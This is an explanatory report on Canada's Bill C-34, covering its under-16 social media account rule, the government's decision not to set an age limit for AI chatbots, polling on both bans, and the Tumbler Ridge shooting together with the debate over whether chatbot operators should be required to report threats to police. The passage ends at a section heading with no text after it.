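# Canada's proposals to bar young people from AI chatbots and social media

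## What Canada has proposed and where the bill stands

In April 2026, members of Canada's governing Liberal Party voted in favour of barring people under 16 from holding social media accounts and from using AI chatbots. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government tabled on 10 June 2026, includes the ban on accounts. It sets no general minimum age for chatbots but would impose safety duties on their operators. The bill is not law. As of 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of hearings left on it, with amendments to follow in the new year.

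C-34 would create two laws. The Digital Safety Act would set the duties of social media, chatbot and other online services, especially towards children (in the bill, anyone under 18). The Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act would create a regulator, the Commission, to enforce those duties. The under-16 account rule is part of the Digital Safety Act, but the Commission could exempt services that have adequate safeguards for children from the rule. The Government of Canada (2026) argued when it announced the bill that existing laws respond after harm has happened, and that very little requires online services to prevent it.

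### The terms

The first-reading text of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a *social media service* as a website or application whose primary purpose is to let users communicate with one another by sharing content. The definition includes live-streaming services and pornography sites where users share the material.

An *AI chatbot* is a program that converses in ordinary language and generates its replies instead of taking them from a script. To count as a *chatbot service* under the bill, a chatbot must be open to the public in Canada and able to simulate a lasting human-like relationship over repeated sessions, such as a friendship, a romance or something like therapy. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, however it is marketed, a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT probably meets it, along with the *companion chatbots* that companies design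 or market as a friend, partner or confidant. The bill has no separate category for companions.

A service that must keep out under-16s needs a way to identify them. *Age verification* checks a person's age against a document or another trusted record. *Age estimation* infers a likely age from a face scan, behaviour on the service or other signals, and it can be wrong by some years. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a blog post on the committee's work, predicts that platforms will use search and posting history to clear most adults, while anyone close to 16 would have to provide photo ID or a face scan. Either way, platforms must check everyone, because they cannot identify 15-year-olds without also determining which users are adults.

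A party resolution records what the members at a convention want. It is non-binding, so ministers can adopt, change or ignore it. In this case, they adopted one ban and dropped the other.

C-34 relies heavily on *regulations*, which are rules that Cabinet (the "Governor in Council" in legal texts) makes under a law after it passes, without another vote in Parliament. Cabinet would decide by regulation which social media services the under-16 account rule covers, so MPs will vote on the rule without a list of those platforms. University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to Cabinet or the Commission. One MP defending the bill told the House that settling everything in the text would take 1,500 pages, which Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) calls implausible.

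Some of this delegation is ordinary, since platforms appear and disappear faster than Parliament can pass laws. Delegation is harder to defend for the exemption, which determines whether a platform has to turn teenagers away at all. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, was asked what standards a platform would have to meet, and he replied that Canada needs a regulator in place to write those guidelines.

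### The stages of a federal bill

A government bill usually starts in the House of Commons. At first reading, a minister introduces it without debate. At second reading, MPs debate its principle and vote on whether to send it further. A committee then hears witnesses and reviews the text clause by clause. It can amend the details, but only within the principle the House has approved. At report stage, the whole House considers the committee's version and may amend it again. Third reading is the final vote in the Commons. The Senate then takes the bill through its own readings. If senators amend the bill, it goes back to the Commons, and both chambers must agree on the same text. The bill becomes law when the Governor General gives royal assent.

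Even then, Cabinet would have to issue an order bringing the Digital Safety Act into force and name the services covered by the account rule before a 15-year-old's account could be closed under C-34.

C-34 has passed first and second reading in the House of Commons and is now in committee. It still has to go through report stage, third reading and the Senate, so some news reports outside Canada are wrong to describe the ban as already passed. In late July, the status page on Parliament's website, Parliament of Canada's *C-34* (2026), listed only first reading as complete, and second reading came later.

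### Why the earlier bills failed

C-34 is the Liberals' third online harms bill in about five years. Bill C-36, a hate speech bill introduced in June 2021, would have let people file complaints about online hate under the Canadian Human Rights Act. It died that August, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called an election and Parliament was dissolved. A separate plan from the same summer would have required platforms to remove flagged content within 24 hours. Civil liberties groups and academics criticized it heavily, and the government went back to consulting experts.

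Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act, followed in February 2024. Its first part looks much like C-34, with duties on social media companies to act responsibly, protect children and remove certain sexual content, and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. The bill would also have changed the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act, including much heavier penalties for hate crimes, and much of the debate was about these changes. MPs were still debating the bill at second reading on 7 June, more than three months after its introduction (openparliament.ca, 2024). In December 2024 the government said it would split the bill so that the child safety part could move faster. A month later Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which formally ended the session and killed C-63 along with every other unfinished government bill.

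Both bills ran out of time rather than losing a vote, C-63 partly because it covered so much else. C-34 does not change the criminal law. The digital rights group OpenMedia notes in *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026) that C-34 repeats much of Part 1 of C-63 but reaches well beyond it, potentially to cloud storage, gaming and message boards. C-34 also adds the under-16 account rule and the chatbot duties. C-63 set no minimum age for social media accounts and did not regulate chatbots as a separate category.

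Canada still has no federal online safety regulator. The privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, can investigate companies and make recommendations, as he did with TikTok over children's data and with Grok over deepfakes. In October 2026 he launched a Children's Privacy Code, which sets out how organisations should handle children's information and is open for comment until 20 January 2027. Dufresne told Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, that he needs more enforcement powers.

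### From the convention to the committee

Ministers were still taking advice on online safety when the party voted at its convention. According to the government's summary, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, it had reconvened its Expert Advisory Group on Online Safety in March, and the group met until May.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 11 April 2026 | Liberal members vote at their convention for both bans |
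| 15 April | Miller says the government is seriously considering a ban |
| 10 June | Miller tables C-34 (first reading) |
| 21 October | Second reading debate opens |
| 29 October | MPs are still debating the bill |
| By 5 November | The bill is before the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, which plans at least 16 hours of hearings |
| Week of 16 November | Planned start of hearings |
| 1 December | Miller appears before the committee |
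| 5 December | One day of public testimony remains |
| Early 2027 | The committee turns to amendments |

Debate on the bill began more than four months after it was tabled, and most of that time fell over the summer. The House then took about two weeks to send it to committee. C-63 had spent far longer at second reading without reaching committee.

### What the parties said at second reading

Liberal MPs defended the bill but described it differently. Kevin Lamoureux and Guillaume Deschênes-Thériault both called it a ban. Michael Coteau argued that simply banning social media would not work, and Brendan Hanley spoke of an "earned exemption model", in which platforms win back their young users by making their services safe. Geist considers "earned exemption" a euphemism, because under the government's plan the ban comes first and any exemption later. His objection is persuasive as long as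 the bill contains neither criteria nor a timeline for exemptions. Some Liberal MPs also admitted to concerns about compulsory age checks.

The Conservatives criticized the regulator and the age checks. Their critic on the file, Rachael Thomas, said there were big questions about the scope of the Commission's authority. Jacob Mantle cited the government's own estimate that appointing the regulator and having it issue rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more. Mantle argued that in the meantime, millions of Canadians would have to prove their age to platforms that might later turn out to be exempt. Tamara Kronis added that the bill sets no expiry date for restrictions the government describes as temporary.

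Collins (2026) reported in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* that the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, joined the Conservatives in asking for more transparency about the regulator and the safeguards. Lamoureux had pressed the Bloc's critic, Martin Champoux, on whether his party at least welcomed the principle of a commission. Collins found MPs generally eager to move the bill forward. Much of what the two opposition parties said was about how the scheme would run and who would be accountable for it, more than whether Parliament should protect children online.

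The New Democrats have little voting power in the Commons. They won seven seats in the 2025 election, short of the twelve a party needs for official status, and without that status they have no regular vote on committees.

### Which amendments could pass

The Liberals did not win a majority in the 2025 election, but they have one now. CP24's *Conservatives vote with Liberals as Bill C-39 heads to committee* (2026) refers to them in October as the majority. They can therefore pass C-34 without another party's support, and an opposition amendment succeeds only if the government accepts it.

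The Liberals' handling of Bill C-22 in June gives some idea of what to expect with C-34. C-22 concerned lawful access, the power of police and security agencies to obtain digital data. According to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*, Conservatives and other opposition parties tried to address the bill's privacy problems, but the government shut down debate and fast-tracked it. Miller repeatedly told the heritage committee that he was open to amendments to C-34. MediaPolicy.ca is sceptical because, in its view, ministers always say so and rarely mean it. It predicts that the Liberals will calmly vote down a number of Conservative proposals.

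The change most likely to succeed is adding gaming platforms, which Miller himself has suggested. In June he had deliberately left them out because their focus is not expressly social media and because covering them would mean intruding on private messages. By 1 December he was considering adding them, as Collins (2026) reported from the committee in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*. Some of the pressure had come from young people. Aany Vital Ramos, a 17-year-old student whom Griffin interviewed in October, named Roblox and Discord as places where many of her peers also want protection.

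Cabinet might be able to cover games without an amendment, because the bill already lets it use regulations to extend two duties, protecting children and being transparent, to other kinds of online service. But the under-16 account rule applies only to social media services, so an amendment would be important if Miller wants that rule to cover a platform like Roblox as well.

Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the committee to delay the account rule until the Commission can vet platforms' digital safety plans, in which operators report their risks and how they address them. Services with good plans could then get their exemption before having to check users' ages. This would answer much of Mantle's complaint, but the rule would start later. Laidlaw also wants the bill to require that the plans cover addictive design and recommender systems. OpenMedia asked for a more independent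 Commission, protection of users' rights in the safety plans, and a rethink of the age checks, according to Schuler's summary of its testimony, *OpenMedia to CHPC*. When Miller appeared, he did not address Laidlaw's point about the plans, and the Conservatives did not ask his officials how they would solve the timing problem.

MediaPolicy.ca expects the amendment stage to centre on the account ban and on online hate, where the Conservatives want the bill to adopt criminal law's stricter definition of hatred. Neither dispute concerns a minimum age for chatbots.

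The government is budgeting as if the bill will pass. Collins reported in early November, before the committee had heard its first witness, that the 2026 budget put the cost of the online safety regulator at $176 million over five years.

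## The April 2026 party votes and the chatbot ban that was dropped

The chatbot ban that C-34 leaves out started as resolution 24360, one of 24 policy proposals on the agenda when the Liberals met in Montreal. Members adopted it on 11 April 2026, the same day as resolution 74312 on social media.

### The two resolutions

Both texts are in the Liberal Party of Canada's *2026 Open Policy Process* (2026), the booklet of resolutions for the convention. Rachel Bendayan, the MP for Outremont in Montreal, wrote the one on social media, and the party's national caucus and its Quebec wing sponsored it. The resolution would require platforms to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, and the government would decide which platforms the rule covers. A new digital safety body would audit them and issue penalties. Industry would get time to prepare, and a review would follow within two years. Unlike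 C-34, which has many of the same provisions, the resolution did not offer platforms an exemption.

Steve La Barbera wrote the much shorter chatbot resolution, and the Quebec wing was its only sponsor. It urged the government to set an age limit of 16 for "all AI chatbots and other potentially harmful forms of AI interaction". The limit would have covered any system able to hold a discussion or give advice, including ChatGPT and companion products such as Character.AI and Replika, so a 15-year-old could not have used ChatGPT even for homework. The only exception was for customer service bots run by legitimate businesses, as long as users could get a copy of the conversation.

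La Barbera's stated reasons were that chatbots make young people less interested in their peers, have drawn some into sexual conversations and have recommended suicide to vulnerable ones. The text mentions numerous cases in Canada and abroad but names none, and it doesn't specify how to check ages or who would enforce the limit. The party therefore gave ministers only a goal for chatbots, which is less to work from than the outline it gave them for social media.

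Patriquin (2026), in *The Liberal Party is gearing up for a tech crackdown*, thought it was no coincidence that the Quebec wing was behind both texts. In May 2025, an all-party commission in the province had already called for limits on social media for children under 14.

### The arguments in Montreal

Bendayan argued that social media companies design addictive products and should answer for letting young children use them. She told reporters she was surprised by how many teenagers supported the idea, partly because "they felt they have no choice but to be on social media", according to a Canadian Press story in the Calgary Journal. This pressure is probably the best argument for a law over leaving the matter to parents, because a 14-year-old who quits alone loses touch with the friends who stay, whereas an age limit applies to the whole group. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because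 a teenager's reasons for using one depend much less on whether friends do.

Jonathan Nuss, who heads the Liberal riding association in Outremont, compared the age limit to the laws that keep children from alcohol and cigarettes. Some Australian children had already found ways around their country's ban, but that did not deter Bendayan. She said in Narcity's *Liberals to debate social media age restrictions* (2026) that plenty of people don't wear seatbelts, and that this is no reason to stop enforcing the rule.

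Carter Scott, a 17-year-old Liberal at his first convention, complained that young people did not get a chance to speak in the floor debate. He also did not trust platforms with the government IDs or face scans they would use to check ages. He thought a breach was likely and could expose the data of thousands of Canadians, young and old. Scott is old enough to keep his account under the ban, but he would have to prove his age.

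Bendayan replied that the vote was only the start of a national conversation, which should include more young people as well as teachers, psychologists and medical experts. She left the question of privacy risks to that conversation too.

### What Carney and Miller said

Prime Minister Mark Carney had not taken a side before the convention. In Tokyo in early March, he said a social media age limit deserved an open debate, but "I don't have a settled view on it." He saw arguments on both sides and noted that such bans had not been in place for long. He also said that Canadian law was "lagging" on online harms and that the government should consider an age of majority in its bill.

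Miller went further on 15 April, four days after the vote, telling reporters that the government was "very seriously" considering a social media ban for children. He said a ban or moratorium "can be an important element, but it can't be the only one".

News outlets disagreed on whether his remark covered AI chatbots as well as social media. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Mulls Age Restrictions on AI Chatbots and Social Media* (2026) reported that he was considering a ban or moratorium on both, although the words it quoted mention only social media. Unpublished's *Liberals look at banning social media for minors as 'important element'* (2026) and Karadeglija's Canadian Press report, *Ottawa ‘very seriously’ considering social media ban for kids, minister says* (2026), took the remark to be about social media alone.

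The narrower reading is more convincing because Karadeglija also reported a separate answer from Miller on chatbots. Miller said he was leaving it to the government's expert group to advise on whether the bill should cover access to them, and added that as chatbots spread and cause harm, their owners "have a responsibility". Even in April, when he was talking about a social media ban, he discussed chatbots in terms of companies' responsibilities to their users.

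### What Canadians told pollsters

Three national polls are relevant to the two bans. For *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), the Angus Reid Institute surveyed 4,005 adults in March and asked 1,812 of them its questions about children. Only Leger, in *Canadians’ Opinions on a Social Media Ban for Children* (2026), asked directly about a chatbot ban. Chan, Wood-MacLean and colleagues (2026) ran their poll, *Survey on Canadians’ Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies*, in the weeks before Miller tabled C-34. All three polls used online panels, which do not sample the population at random, so none has a true margin of error.

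| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angus Reid Institute | 11 to 17 March | 1,812 | 75% support "a full ban on social media use for anyone under 16" | No question on a ban |
| Leger | 1 to 4 May | 1,848 | 70% support banning access for under-16s | 69% support banning access for under-16s |
| Chan and colleagues | 11 May to 4 June | 1,306 | 76% support a full ban below "a set age" | 83% want the same or similar rules as for social media |

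Support for the ban in the Angus Reid poll is less firm than it looks. When the institute asked for the right minimum age for social media, 55% of respondents with children at home and 47% of the others picked an age below 16. Some people who support a full ban for under-16s would therefore also allow a 14- or 15-year-old on social media. And 72% of respondents, including 70% of the ban's supporters, said that parents, not governments, should be mainly responsible for regulating teenagers' use. Angus Reid also asked about using social media, while the resolution and C-34 are about having accounts.

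Public opinion does not explain why the government treated chatbots more leniently than social media. In Leger's poll, Canadians were at least as strict about chatbots. Strong support was slightly higher for the chatbot ban (44%) than for the social media ban (41%), though Leger's web summary swaps these two figures. Asked when children should be able to use each technology independently, 40% said 17 or older for chatbots, compared with 29% for social media.

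Among respondents with children 16 or younger at home, 52% worried that a chatbot ban would cut young people off from useful tools, compared with 39% of all respondents. Support for the ban was lowest in Quebec, at 61%, even though the province's Liberals proposed it. Across the country, 60% of respondents lacked confidence that companies could enforce age limits effectively.

The 83% that Chan and colleagues report combines people who wanted exactly the same rules for chatbots with people who wanted rules but "different requirements". The question did not mention a ban, so the figure does not measure support for one. C-34's approach to chatbots would satisfy many of these respondents.

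Chan and colleagues also found 76% support for a temporary moratorium, under which platforms would suspend children's access until they prove their product is safe. They conclude that Canadians are not insisting on an outright ban. But respondents rated the ban and the moratorium separately, so the equal figures do not show which they prefer. The group behind the survey, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, gets part of its funding from Canadian Heritage, Miller's department.

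### How the chatbot ban fell away

In October 2025, months before the convention, artificial intelligence minister Evan Solomon said that a coming privacy bill could include an age limit for chatbots, according to Global News' *Age restrictions for AI chatbots may be in new privacy bill*. He was vaguer at the convention, where he told Patriquin that people wanted "some guardrails" and that Canada needed a "pragmatic balance" between the American free-for-all and Europe's heavier regulation.

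Much of the outside advice was about regulating chatbots, which does not require barring anyone from using them. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February drew attention to ChatGPT, McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argued that the planned online harms law should cover chatbots. It said that if Canada had already had a regulator with power over chatbots, the government would have known how OpenAI flags dangerous content and when it alerts the police. Laidlaw, who sits on the government's expert group, said in rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026) that she did not see how a new bill could leave out a technology "facilitating some of the most harm to vulnerable adults and children".

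In mid-May, Osman and Patriquin (2026), in *Canada is considering an AI chatbot ban for kids*, cited three unnamed sources who confirmed that the government would go ahead with the social media ban and was still debating whether to extend it to chatbots. The subheading described age restrictions for chatbots as likely. But restricting chatbots was proving more complicated, and the government had not decided which kinds a ban would cover. Miller's spokesperson said the government had made no decisions.

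Osman and Patriquin write that a chatbot ban was harder because it raised constitutional and privacy questions and conflicted with the government's plans to get more Canadians using AI. Laidlaw, whom the government had asked about the idea, told Osman and Patriquin that children don't necessarily need Instagram but do have legitimate uses for AI, including training for future jobs. That would make a broad ban vulnerable in court.

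Ministers also heard from young people. A photograph on Geist's site shows Miller and Solomon at Gen(Z)AI, a national youth assembly on artificial intelligence. In a policy brief based on the assembly's work, Hayes describes it as a joint project of the McGill centre, the Dialogue on Technology Project and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. *AI Chatbots and You*, an online consultation, includes a recommendation from the assembly for an independent public body to oversee chatbots and help users who complain about them. The government chose an approach that fits this recommendation, but that does not show that the assembly changed a minister's mind.

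Miller tabled C-34 on 10 June, less than four weeks after Osman and Patriquin's report, without the age limit for chatbots. When reporters asked why, he said chatbots differ from social media because, although they can be "very damaging towards kids", they also have an important role in education and in the government's AI strategy, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026). He thought both technologies could be made safe, and he promised to keep a "close eye" on chatbots. He told Global News it was too soon for an age limit because chatbots were "very much an evolving playing field" and needed more study.

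In his statement in the Government of Canada release, Solomon calls for clear rules that protect children, build trust and hold companies accountable. He does not explain there why the rules include an age limit for social media but not for AI chatbots.

Miller's stated reasons were about usefulness and timing. The government may also have been concerned about losing in court, since it had asked for Laidlaw's advice, and about the difficulty of deciding what to ban. Miller gave neither of these reasons, and both are inferences from what Laidlaw and The Logic's reporters said.

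Miller's argument about education is reasonable for ChatGPT and similar assistants. It is much weaker for a companion app that offers a simulated girlfriend, which has no obvious place in a classroom. The government could have set a minimum age for companion chatbots alone, or let under-16s use general assistants at school. In his answers, Miller did not explain why it did neither.

The timing argument is also weaker than it sounds, because C-34 already defines a chatbot service and imposes duties on its operator. If the technology is settled enough for those rules, its pace of change alone cannot rule out an age limit, though thin evidence of harm might.

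### Geist's case against a chatbot ban

Geist had made a much fuller case before the bill appeared. In *Government Has a Choice*, he accepts that chatbots need regulation but argues that barring children from them is an even worse idea than barring them from social media. He repeated the point to a Senate committee on 6 May, calling a chatbot ban worse "on every relevant factor" (Geist, 2026).

He first argues that a ban would be hard to define. A ban on consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude would leave the same models available through other apps. A wider ban would cover AI features that are now widespread, including Google's search summaries, Microsoft's Copilot in Office and the AI built into Apple's operating systems. Each added service would also have to check its users' ages, so adults would have to show ID for a growing share of what they do online. In his Senate testimony he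 warned that the alternative, age estimation, often relies on monitoring users' friends and messages and can be biased against racialized minorities.

Geist also expects a ban to push teenagers towards worse products. A teenager who cannot use ChatGPT might run an open-source model on a laptop or find an offshore service with no safety team. The big companies at least have staff working on safety, systems that direct suicidal users to help, and reputations to protect. A ban would also deny every child the educational and accessibility benefits of the mainstream tools. He adds that it would probably infringe the Charter's protection of expression, which covers receiving ideas as well as conveying them.

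His last and weakest objection is that nobody had yet tested a chatbot ban, and that early results from Australia's social media ban were poor. Every new policy is untested at first, and by the same reasoning Canada should not have tried the duties in C-34 either.

Instead of a ban, Geist wants companies to disclose their safety policies. He also wants a modernized privacy law that covers what AI systems can infer about people, and an enforceable duty to act responsibly. He thinks companies can adapt a chatbot to a child's age more easily than a social media feed, because a chatbot produces each reply in response to a user. He notes that Anthropic's terms already require Claude users to be at least 18, and that OpenAI's require ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's consent if they are under 18. Of these proposals, C-34 takes up the duty to act responsibly, and it leaves age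 limits to the companies.

Other critics kept making similar arguments after the bill appeared. In *Should we ban kids from AI chatbots?*, Burns (2026) wrote that a growing number of researchers, policy analysts and civil liberties advocates think blunt bans may do harm.

Bendayan's seatbelt comparison gives supporters a partial answer, since a rule can be worth having even if some people break it. Running a model on a laptop takes more effort than opening an app, and some children would not bother. But the comparison doesn't address the risk that a teenager locked out of ChatGPT may move to something more dangerous, because a driver who skips the seatbelt stays in the same car.

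A narrower, temporary ban would be better. Most of the benefits that Geist and Miller describe come from general assistants, so children would lose much less if a minimum age applied only to companion chatbots. Osman and Patriquin note that both chambers of the US Congress were considering bills of this kind. For social media, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) advised the government to "pause under-16 access, don't ban". The government could do the same for companion chatbots, barring under-16s from a product until the company shows that it is safe for them.

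This would also address a concern raised by the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who favours age limits for social media. At a Toronto summit in May, he warned that AI will be "a totally different animal" if governments take five or ten years to act on it, but he did not recommend a chatbot ban. A pause could protect children while the government sets up the Commission, as long as the pause did not have to wait for the regulator.

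General assistants can also act as a friend or partner, so a pause limited to products marketed as companions would not cover a 14-year-old who confides in ChatGPT every night. Basing the pause on a system's capabilities instead would bring back most of the problems Geist describes.

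## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the ChatGPT account

A mass shooting by a former ChatGPT user put chatbots on the government's agenda. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town of about 2,400 people in northern British Columbia. She then shot dead an education assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at the town's secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT, a general assistant, in June 2025 over conversations involving gun violence, but had not told the police. She was too old to be covered by either of the bans that Liberal members later adopted.

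### What OpenAI knew and did

OpenAI has confirmed that its automated systems flagged the account in June 2025, and that staff considered referring it to law enforcement, decided that the conversations did not warrant it, and closed the account, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). The company's policy was to tell police about a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", as quoted by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

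After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI contacted the RCMP, the federal police, only after the attack. CIPPIC, a public interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, points out that her identity was public by then.

Accounts differ on what happened inside OpenAI in June 2025. People suing the company claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The B.C. government alleges that the company's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them. OpenAI maintains that the threat fell short of its threshold. These are claims in lawsuits, and no court has ruled on them.

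B.C. also asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It might have, because the RCMP already knew Van Rootselaar. Officers had responded to several mental health calls, the latest in spring 2025, and had at one point seized guns from the home and later returned them to their owner. They could have considered a report from OpenAI alongside that history, perhaps before they returned the guns. But the police had far more information about her than OpenAI did, and they did not prevent the attack either.

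The timing also complicates B.C.'s claim, because there may have been no plan for this attack to report at the time of the ban in June 2025. US prosecutors have charged an American man with conspiring with Van Rootselaar. They allege that the two discussed preparations in private Discord messages beginning in November 2025, five months after the ban.

### What the government demanded

Ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, two weeks after the shooting. AI minister Evan Solomon said they left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

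OpenAI replied two days later in a letter to Solomon from its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). In a passage quoted in The Logic's *OpenAI commits stronger safety protocols*, she wrote that under its new protocol the company would tell the police about Van Rootselaar's first account if it came across the same conversations now. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police and said OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria.

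OpenAI had conceded that it would now report the same account to police under its new criteria. The company had set those criteria itself, and no Canadian regulator had approved or could enforce them. The change also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have reported other accounts it had reviewed under the old criteria. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in early March, Solomon asked Altman to have the company reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP.

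Before it sued, the B.C. government (2026) said OpenAI's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected.

### The lawsuits and investigations

| Proceeding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in US federal court in California | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them all; a judge has ordered the release of the shooter's chats |
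| Investigation by B.C.'s privacy commissioner | Ongoing; OpenAI is challenging an order for documents in B.C. Supreme Court |
| RCMP investigation of the attack | The motive is still under investigation |
| US prosecution of the alleged accomplice | Prosecutors charged him in October with conspiracy to murder; a judge denied him bail |

Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that another 30 followed in September, from plaintiffs including school staff and students. B.C. Premier David Eby said the new suits were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, which he called disgraceful, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The province and the local school district have since sued as well.

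OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. In November the company added the broader defences that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police. The free speech defence fits complaints about what ChatGPT wrote better than the complaint that employees should have contacted the police.

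Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, bases his duty-to-warn argument on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. According to McIntyre, OpenAI responds that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it leaves open whether a company that invites people to confide in its product should have a comparable duty. Bill C-34's definition of a chatbot service covers systems that can simulate therapeutic support, but the bill does not impose a therapist's duty to warn.

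The shooter's ChatGPT conversations may soon be public. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December that OpenAI had not justified keeping them secret (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She set their release for 8 December, with redactions for material such as weapons advice. The June 2025 messages should help show whether the company's reviewers saw a plan or something much vaguer.

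The B.C. privacy commissioner's investigation could also reveal internal records. The commissioner's office asked OpenAI for information, then ordered it to produce documents, and the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### What C-34 would change

Four months after Fraser threatened legislation, the government tabled a bill that still leaves the decision to call the police with the company. Section 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP, what information to provide and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025, because it requires neither a plan nor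 an imminent attack. However, the Commission could choose to recommend notification in only some of these cases.

Operators would also have to describe in their digital safety plans the criteria, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify police, so an operator with no criteria could comply by reporting that it has none. An operator that notified police would have to tell the Commission how many times it did so, which agencies it contacted and in what circumstances. The public version of the plan would leave out the circumstances.

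The bill as tabled creates no duty to report a threat. It leaves that question to a later ministerial review of the Act under section 128.

Under these provisions, the government would have known OpenAI's threshold before the shooting, and the Commission could have told the company that it was too high. But the plans would not have revealed the most important decision in this case, which was not to refer the account. The House of Commons of Canada text requires the plans to include the number of notifications, and OpenAI made none. It does not require the number of accounts that reviewers considered referring but did not. Cabinet or the Commission could close this gap without an amendment, because regulations can add to what the plans must include.

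Under section 12, the Act also does not require an operator to search its service for harmful content. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's account because it had chosen to scan for misuse. A company that scans less would find fewer threats to report.

The bill would also give private messages on social media more protection from this kind of scrutiny than it gives chatbot conversations. The duties on social media services do not apply to private messages, so the plans would not have to cover threats in them, but there is no such exclusion for chatbot conversations. Many users probably regard the two as equally private.

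### Should companies have to call the police?

The argument for a mandatory duty starts from June 2025, when OpenAI had a warning, its staff discussed calling the police, and the company alone decided whether to do so. If it was wrong, most of the harm would fall on others. A legal duty would give every operator the same threshold, which a company could not quietly raise later to save money or avoid bad publicity. The police could also check a name against gun licences and earlier calls, which OpenAI's staff cannot do.

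The main practical objection is that very few people who talk about violence go on to commit it. Suppose 10 million Canadians use chatbots, 20 of them are planning a serious attack, and an automated system flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. The system would correctly flag 18 people and wrongly flag about 10,000. If the operator sent every flag to the RCMP, only about one report in 560 would concern a real planner.

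Now suppose trained staff read every flagged conversation before it goes to the police. They dismiss 99% of the false alarms, but also 3 of the 18 real threats. The police would get 115 reports, a workload they could handle, and 15 of those, or about one in eight, would be real. But the system would now miss 5 of the 20 planners, including 3 whose messages an employee had read and dismissed.

The figures are invented, and real ones could be much better or worse, but they show that the objection is far stronger against a duty to forward automated flags than against a duty that applies after human review. Van Rootselaar's account had reached human review. The figures also show that no threshold would eliminate misses, so one missed attack cannot by itself prove that a threshold was wrong.

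A penalty for failing to report would push companies to report too much, since no employee would lose a job for sending the RCMP an unnecessary report. Novelists, gamers and teenagers making tasteless jokes would risk a visit from the police, and such a visit can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis.

A duty to report would also change what companies do with everyone else's private conversations, which the law would treat as potential evidence. Companies can only report what they read, so lawmakers would eventually face pressure to require scanning, which section 12 currently rules out. Without a scanning requirement, the duty would give companies a reason to read fewer conversations.

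The third objection is that police reporting could deter people who want help. Someone frightened by violent thoughts may type them into a chatbot because telling a person feels too risky. C-34 would require the chatbot to direct a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously harm someone to a human crisis service. If the same message also triggered a police report, some users would stop disclosing these thoughts, and the operator would lose both the chance to help and the warning. It is uncertain how many people would react this way, but they would include some of those the law most needs to reach.

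The government was right not to make reporting mandatory yet, but the guidelines are too weak on their own. Operators should have to record every case in which a human reviewer considered notifying police and the company decided against it, and the Commission should be able to inspect those records. Within a year or two, the Commission would know how often companies set aside serious warnings, and Parliament needs that evidence to draft a narrow duty to report. That duty could cover specific threats that a trained reviewer judges credible, but not automated flags.

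### Would a ban at 16 have applied?

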